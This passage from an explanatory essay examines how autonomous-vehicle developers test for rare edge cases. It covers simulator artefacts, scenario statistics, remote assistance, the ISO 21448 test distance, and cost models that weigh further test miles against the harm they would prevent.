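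Even a good simulator's findings would be hard to confirm. Waymo's fleet would take about 25 weeks on average to meet a type of edge case that occurs once per 100 million miles, and engineers would normally fix the fault before then. A developer could still look for confirmation by running the unfixed software on recordings of similar real scenes.

Some generated failures come from errors in the simulator. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes keeping separate records of what a tester requested, what the simulator produced and whether the result was valid. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produces a daytime scene with no pedestrian, the request does not count as covered. An emergency stop does not count as a driving failure if a break in the simulator's map caused it.

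Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, mostly hard braking and collisions. They classified 690 of them, or 57%, as artefacts and only 230 as valid failures of the driving software. They also requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a generative driving simulator, half of them for five seconds and half for 7.5 seconds. It completed 174 of the shorter runs but only 130 of the longer ones.

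Cui and colleagues' stopping rule ends a search when recent tests have added almost no new valid conditions or kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough and artefacts are rare. In one example, which used results constructed to resemble a generative simulator's output, the search stopped after 66 tests. They do not claim that meeting the rule makes a vehicle safe. In a simulator, as on the road, many rare kinds of failure may remain after a stretch of testing that reveals no new ones.

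Deciding which failures belong together was also difficult. When the researchers reviewed the labels on a sample of 141 events, the initial and reviewed labels matched exactly for only 41%, mainly because of disagreements over duplicates. They matched perfectly on which events were artefacts.

Koopman expects generated training data to help with some edge cases that combine familiar things, but he doubts that it will be enough. Generating a scene also doesn't show how often it occurs on real roads. Importance sampling works for close cut-ins because engineers can estimate how often drivers make them. They have no comparable estimate for an elephant in the road, so a crash in that scene may expose a fault but cannot contribute to a reliable estimate of the crash rate.

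### The missing link to risk on the road

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, find the same gap in scenario-based testing generally. They say current practice cannot establish when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than ordinary driving, or how a simulator's inaccuracies affect the result. Even covering every scenario on a list leaves the remaining risk unknown.

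As a starting point, they propose estimating the probability of failure in a randomly chosen real scenario:

Failure probability per scenario = Σ (share of real traffic × failure probability in that kind of scenario)

A developer therefore needs to know how common each kind of scenario is and how often the vehicle fails in it. New roads and roadworks keep changing the mix of scenarios.

Carefully chosen scenarios do not always find more faults than a random sample of traffic. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of scenario, and a fault causes failures in 1% of tests of one kind. That kind gets 100 tests, which have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If that kind of scenario makes up only 0.1% of real traffic, 10,000 randomly sampled scenarios would have about a 10% chance of revealing it. If it makes up 20%, the random sample would almost certainly reveal the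 fault.

Finding more faults may not make the vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A search that found only faults like these would resemble testing in Koopman's world B, with many successful fixes but little improvement in safety.

One proposal for checking a simulator's accuracy is to test whether simulated and real failure rates agree closely enough. In a worked example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. An improved simulator gives 58 in 2,000, or 2.9%, and passes a test that allows the estimates to differ by up to two percentage points. The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.8%. After allowing for the possible two-point error, the developer can say with 90% confidence that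 the rate on the road is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range at the same confidence, about 2.1% to 4.7%, so in this example the 50,000 simulated scenarios add nothing to what the developer knew about the rate on the road. To benefit from them, the developer would have to show a closer match between simulation and road, which requires more road tests. The comparison is harder for crashes, which are much rarer than near misses. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing very different failures.

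### Recognising the unfamiliar and asking for help

Companies employ remote assistants to deal with edge cases they missed, which Koopman thinks shows they have already accepted that they cannot train for every one. Recognising surprises and asking for help could bring a large benefit even when the tail is heavy. In Koopman's world B, unsafe surprises still occur about once every million miles after a billion test miles. If the vehicle recognised 90% of surprises in time, and slowing down and asking for help dealt safely with 90% of those, only 19% would remain dangerous. The average distance between dangerous surprises would rise to 5.3 million miles, even if engineers had found none of these types in advance.

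Koopman gives four conditions for remote assistance to work safely:

1. The vehicle must know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant must understand the situation.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control over the vehicle to resolve it.
4. The company must keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the vehicle may be unable to catch them.

Deciding when to request help is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Koopman gives the example of software trained only on dry roads and wet roads. A flooded or frozen road is very different from its training data, while a damp road falls between the two conditions in that data. The software might treat the damp road as dry and never request help. He considers the detection of such cases far from solved.

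A more sensitive detector would miss fewer unfamiliar situations but raise more false alarms. If it raised one false alarm per 1,000 miles and genuine surprises occurred once per million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles each week would send its assistants about 4,000 false alarms and at most four genuine calls in that time. The assistants might become less careful after so many false alarms.

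Detection also has to lead to the right response: the Waymo vehicle in the flood recall had detected the water.

An assistant who joins late may not know what has already happened. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the vehicle, and a "road closed" sign that the vehicle passed a quarter of a mile back. Reviewing earlier footage takes time, and he estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. In 20 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 580 metres. The vehicle therefore has to slow down or stop by itself before the assistant can help, and stopping on a freeway can be dangerous.

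Even when the assistant understands the problem, company policy may prevent them from moving the vehicle remotely. They can also give a wrong answer. A vehicle that requests help because it cannot identify the colour of a traffic light has no good way to detect that the assistant has misread a red light. Koopman calls for training, qualification and monitoring to keep such errors rare. He also wants companies to plan for a surge of calls during a power cut, hurricane or earthquake.

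His essay gives no figures for how often robotaxis ask for help, though staffing depends on it. If each call took two minutes, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would keep about eight assistants busy around the clock at one call per 100 miles, and about 80 at one call per 10 miles. A developer could reduce calls by making the vehicle less cautious, so a falling call rate would not necessarily mean the software had improved.

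Calls for help can also help engineers find new types of edge cases. Many record an unfamiliar situation before anyone is harmed, and engineers can recreate it in a simulator with many variations. Koopman urges companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story. Like Tesla's uploads, though, the call records will leave out many situations in which the vehicle was wrongly confident.

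## Deciding when more miles are not worth their cost

No amount of driving can show that a developer has found every type of edge case, so the developer needs another basis for deciding when to stop testing. It can set an acceptable failure rate in advance and drive far enough to show that the vehicle meets it. It can also compare the cost of the next discovery with the harm it would prevent. In practice, companies rely partly on judgement and budgets. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies. One described releasing a system in stages with mileage targets, and two said that time and resources limited how much they tested. None reported an established way to tell when the tested scenarios covered enough. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, so the companies may not be typical.

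### The distance in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for hazards that arise although no component has broken, such as when software mistakes a shadow in a working camera's image for a car. It covers systems from emergency braking to fully automated driving and includes mistakes by remote operators. ISO began studying a working draft of a revision in July 2026.

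*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes step by step through the standard's worked example for automatic emergency braking. An emergency brake can intervene when nothing is in the way, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. To set a limit on how often this may happen, the example uses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions as a benchmark. Dividing the miles that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the average distance between collisions. The developer can multiply that distance by a safety factor to make the limit stricter. The acceptable rate, A, is one divided by the resulting distance.

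The developer then drives a set distance, and the system passes if it never brakes needlessly:

Distance = −ln(α) / A

Here α is the largest acceptable chance that a system worse than A passes by luck. The calculation is the same as for the 3/m limit, but it solves for the mileage at a fixed rate. If human drivers had one rear-end collision per million miles (an invented figure), 95% confidence would take 3 million miles and 99% would take 4.6 million.

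ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give the level in the standard's example as 67% and say that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. By the formula, 99% requires 4.2 times the distance for 67% and 4.6 times the distance for 63%. At 63% confidence, the required distance is 1/A, or one million miles in the invented case. A system that brakes needlessly at exactly the acceptable rate would have a 37% chance of passing that test.

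If the system brakes needlessly before the test ends, it fails. Depending on how severe the event could have been, engineers then modify the system and start a new test. They can't extend the old test, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Restarting with an unchanged system has the same effect. At 95% confidence, a system that brakes needlessly at exactly the acceptable rate has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

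Good systems can also fail the test. One that brakes needlessly at half the allowed rate would fail 78% of the time, and one that does so at a tenth of the allowed rate would still fail 26% of the time. A developer that wants to pass at the first attempt needs a system far better than the benchmark.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies only to the behaviour the developer counted and to conditions like those in the test. A brake that never activates without cause may still activate too late, so the developer has to set a separate target for late activation. Like any clean record, a pass also gives no upper bound on the number of edge-case types still unfound.

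The benchmark is strict because it treats every needless intervention as if it caused a collision, which most would not. But it is also lenient, because it allows the brake as many needless interventions as there are human rear-end collisions, and no brake prevents all of those collisions. If a brake prevented half of them and each permitted needless intervention caused a collision, the total would rise by 50%.

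For a vehicle that does all the driving, the method soon becomes impractical because the benchmark events, such as deaths, are much rarer. A draft of a related ISO document suggests that vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that deriving the distance the same way as for those systems would give an unreachable target. The suggested amount therefore can't rest on the same statistical argument.

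### Ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten ways to reduce the test distance. They rated each on four criteria: whether the reduction can be calculated, whether the method could make the result invalid, whether anything needed to apply it is missing, and how much the tester must know about the system's internal workings. They describe the ratings as subjective. The review's cautious findings are more credible because the car-parts supplier Continental, which funded the work, would presumably welcome shorter tests.

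A developer can test over far fewer miles by accounting for the fact that most needless braking interventions are harmless. Suppose a car is close behind in one intervention in ten, and one in five of those cases ends in a collision. Only one needless intervention in 50 then causes a collision, so the acceptable rate of interventions is 50 times higher and the test shrinks from 3 million miles to 60,000. This shorter test is adequate only if both fractions are accurate. If one intervention in ten actually caused a collision, the test should have been 300,000 miles long.

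Accepting less confidence also shortens the test, but it raises the chance that a bad system passes. Bayesian statistics can have a similar effect. With the Jeffreys prior, which favours low failure rates, the required distance falls from 3 million miles to 1.9 million without any new evidence about the brake. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. Knowledge from earlier vehicles might, but there is no standard way to turn it into a prior.

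Sequential testing lets a developer check results as they arrive and continue after an event instead of starting again. This can save miles when events occur, but it helps little when there are none. To drive less than the standard's distance at 99% confidence, a developer would have to accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

The other six methods have different weaknesses:

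| Method | Where the saving comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting precursors | False collision predictions are more common than needless braking, so their rate takes fewer miles to measure | The share that leads to braking may change from one system to the next |
| Independent channels | Each channel can meet a less demanding target by itself | The channels may share a weakness |
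| High-yield routes | Difficult routes produce more failures per mile | The review found no study that converts the results into a justified reduction |
| Extreme value analysis | Near misses help to predict rarer failures | The answer depends heavily on how the analyst measures a near miss |
| Replaying recorded drives | New software can run on old sensor data | New sensors would have recorded something different |
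| Scenario-based testing | Engineers stage events instead of waiting for them | There is no agreed coverage threshold or direct conversion to miles |

The review found that none of the ten approaches is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and that none can fully replace field testing. Even scenario-based testing depends on road data to check whether the scenarios cover enough.

### The Aachen cost model

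The ISO distance does not account for the cost of a mile. In *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023), Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University modelled how cost affects the choice of when to stop recording real scenarios and start generating artificial ones.

They treat each scenario as a point on a chart and draw an ellipse around it, inside which no further scenario is needed. The area covered by all the ellipses together is the coverage so far. As recordings accumulate, new ellipses increasingly overlap old ones, so each adds less area. The team fits a Weibull curve, which rises and then levels off:

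Area covered by x scenarios = a(1 − e^(−bxᶜ))

The constant a is the area at which the curve levels off, and b and c determine how quickly it gets there. The estimated coverage is the area covered so far divided by a.

Their example used drone recordings of German intersections and described each scenario by two numbers, the speeds at which a road user entered and left. From 13,599 such pairs, they estimated coverage at 81.52% of a total predicted by the curve, which they assumed levels off. When they tried a larger data set of about 1.6 million trajectories, including some invalid ones, the fit did not stabilise and the predicted total kept rising slowly. They also note that if all the recordings come from daytime, the estimate holds only for daytime.

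Recording is expensive mainly because valid scenarios need labels. The team's experts estimated that labelling a ten-second scenario costs €90 if it was recorded by a drone, €240 if by roadside sensors and €740 if by sensors on a vehicle. At those prices, labelling 13,599 scenarios would cost about €1.2 million, €3.3 million or €10.1 million respectively.

A generator trained on the recordings can produce more scenarios for much less money, but some will be unrealistic, so somebody has to check a sample. Suppose that 10% are invalid and the developer wants to estimate that share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The model's standard sample-size formula then requires 865 scenarios.

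The team calculates the total cost of reaching the required coverage for each possible point of switching from recording scenarios to generating them, and picks the cheapest. Switching too early leaves the generator with too little training data, so it makes more errors, needs more checking and may never reach the required coverage. A developer that switches too late pays to record scenarios that the generator could have supplied. When recording costs more, the best switching point moves earlier, and the total cost rises by a smaller percentage than the recording cost. Demanding more coverage raised costs more steeply than demanding fewer errors.

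Glasmacher and colleagues found that generated scenarios could economically replace some real scenarios, but not all. Their model fills gaps between known speeds and does not include the value of discovering that something other than speed matters, which is the purpose of searching for edge cases.

### The cost of the next find

The same reasoning works for edge cases if the developer counts finds instead of area. Driving one more mile costs the price per mile and yields, on average, as many new types as the discovery rate. Therefore

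Cost of the next find = price per mile / discovery rate

The cost of more miles includes the vehicle and the safety driver, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also includes data storage, labelling and model training.

As an illustration, suppose that a fleet finds 100 types in its first million miles, that finds then grow with the square root of mileage (the power law with a = 0.5), and that each mile costs $5:

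| Miles driven | Types found | Average cost per find so far | Cost of the next find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 million | 316 | $158,000 | $316,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 1 billion | 3,162 | $1.58 million | $3.16 million |

Finding the next edge case always costs twice the average for those found so far. A manager who divides total spending to date by the number of edge cases found will therefore think testing is twice as productive as it now is.

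Developers have to estimate the discovery rate from recent finds, and the estimate gets more expensive as finds become scarcer. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 finds. After 100 million miles, collecting that many takes another 20 million miles of driving and costs $100 million.

A rule that reacts to a short quiet spell can stop much too early. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a cost-based rule on image classifiers, starting with the images about which the software was least certain. Checking an image cost $1 and finding an error was worth $20, so checking should stop when fewer than 5% of images reveal an error. In the main experiment, the rule used the latest 20 images and stopped after 2,348 of 10,000, with 79% of the errors found. Another rule, which stopped only after 50 images in a row without an error, checked about 940 more images and found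 about 133 more errors. The 20-image rule had stopped during a stretch where errors were scarce by chance, even though 14% of the extra images contained errors, nearly three times the break-even rate.

### What a find is worth

Software engineers have long treated stopping as a question of cost. According to *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019), Dalal and Mallows framed it in 1988 as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from the faults that remain. For a vehicle, the expected loss from one type of edge case is

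Value of a find = arrival rate × planned fleet miles × chance of harm × cost of harm

Suppose a fleet will drive a billion miles on its current design, and one type of edge case arises once per 10 million miles. The fleet would meet it 100 times. If one encounter in 1,000 is fatal, with one death each time, that means 0.1 expected deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, so finding this type would be worth $1.42 million minus the cost of the repair.

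That seems to justify driving well past 100 million miles, where the next find costs $1 million. But the next type found at that point will probably be much rarer than one per 10 million miles. The square-root curve shows how much rarer. Its discovery rate, which is also the residual rate, falls by a fraction 1/(2m) with each mile driven after m miles. Dividing that fall by the number of finds per mile gives the average arrival rate of the next type found:

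Arrival rate of the next find ≈ 1/(2m)

After 100 million miles, the next find therefore arrives about once per 200 million miles. The fleet would meet it five times, and finding it is worth only $71,000. Testing stops paying much earlier, when the rising cost of a find meets its falling value. With the same invented numbers and no repair costs, that point depends on how far the fleet will drive:

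| Planned fleet miles | Test miles when driving stops paying | Cost and value of the next find | Deaths per 100 million miles from types not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.7 million | $192,000 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion | 17 million | $414,000 | 1.2 |
| 10 billion | 80 million | $892,000 | 0.56 |

A larger planned fleet justifies more testing because each repair prevents harm over more miles, but the increase is less than proportional. Ten times the fleet mileage justifies 4.6 times the testing.

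Some failures are so rare that finding them is worth very little at any realistic scale. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) gives the example of failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing, which a developer might knowingly leave as a residual risk.

### Cheaper miles and cheaper finds

If the price per mile falls from $5 to 5 cents, the billion-mile fleet should test for 369 million miles instead of 17 million. This is the economic case for collecting data from customers' cars, if those miles reveal new types equally well.

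A cheaper alternative to driving lowers the mileage at which the developer should stop. Suppose a simulator could find the same types for $200,000 each. Finding the next type on the road would cost that much after 4 million miles, so the developer should switch to the simulator then instead of driving on to 17 million.

The comparison holds only if the simulator finds the types of edge cases that road driving would have revealed, not just variations on known failures. Developers can check this by keeping some vehicles on the road after the switch. If those vehicles keep encountering types that the simulator missed, the road miles were worth more than estimated in the comparison.

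### Who bears the risk in paid service

A company keeps discovering edge cases after it releases its vehicles. Passengers then pay for the miles, so finding the next one may cost the company almost nothing. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) argues that developers need data from customers' vehicles if fixed roadside recordings are not representative enough. ISO 21448 requires developers to keep monitoring after release.

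This weakens the financial case for testing beforehand. The table's value for a find is calculated as if, without testing, the fault would stay in the fleet for all its planned miles. If the company instead noticed and fixed each fault the first time a customer's vehicle met that type of surprise, a test find would prevent only one encounter, worth $14,200. On the invented numbers, further testing would then cost more than it saved after about 20,000 miles. Vehicles released at that point would meet a surprise about every 2,800 miles and would initially cause about 35 deaths per 100 million miles.

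Real companies don't learn that fast. A harmless first encounter may go unnoticed, and a fix can take many months, as it did for Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. But a company that can learn even imperfectly from cars in service has a reason to release them earlier. The first encounters then expose not only passengers, who ordered the ride, but also people who never chose to take part, such as children getting off a school bus.

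The company's costs may also differ from the cost of the harm. If it expects a death to cost it $1 million in compensation and lost business, instead of $14.2 million, the billion-mile fleet stops testing after 2.9 million miles. Unfound types would then cause 2.9 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.2. Regulators can bring the two costs closer together by making failures more expensive for the company, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways.

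Staged release limits the damage while engineers work on a fix. Suppose one type of edge case occurs once per million miles and takes two weeks to fix. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet it about eight more times in that period, while a pilot fleet driving 40,000 miles a week would have about an 8% chance of meeting it again.

### When driving stops paying before the vehicle is safe

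The cost rule weighs the cost of the next test mile against the harm it would prevent, regardless of how safe human drivers are. In the illustration, a company planning a billion miles of service should stop testing at 17 million miles, when edge-case types not yet found would still cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.10 for all US traffic in 2025. A company planning only 100 million miles should stop while its vehicles are still more than twice as deadly as human drivers. The 10-billion-mile fleet would be safer per mile than the other two, but would still have 56 expected deaths if the company fixed nothing once the fleet was in service.

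A heavy tail makes the difference larger. In Koopman's world B, a new surprise turns up about once per million miles, so at $5 a mile, finding each one costs $5 million from the start. Suppose one surprise in ten is fatal. For a fleet that will drive a billion miles, finding one type of surprise is worth only about $14,000, because the fleet would have just a 1% chance of meeting it. Driving more miles to find surprises therefore never pays for itself, even though the vehicle kills people at about nine times the human rate.

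*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes a cost model for ordinary software that adds the costs of testing, repairs during testing, and more expensive repairs after release. If testing or delay is expensive enough, the cheapest policy is not to test at all. That may be acceptable for a program whose failures only annoy its users.

A developer with a safety target can't stop testing just because more testing would cost too much. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) gives a rule that stops testing only when the total size of the undetected bugs falls below a preset threshold. The equivalent for a vehicle is a limit on the rate of undiscovered edge cases, with each type weighted by the harm it does. The developer can still compare costs to choose how to reach that limit.

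If more driving would cost too much and the vehicle still misses the target, the developer can redesign it, restrict where or when it operates, or keep it off the road. Restricting operation can lower the surprise rate much faster than driving more to find and fix problems. Suppose that in world B a tenth of the miles, perhaps freeways at night, produced half of the surprises. Excluding those miles would leave a surprise rate 44% lower, while halving the rate by drive-fail-fix would take 69 billion miles.
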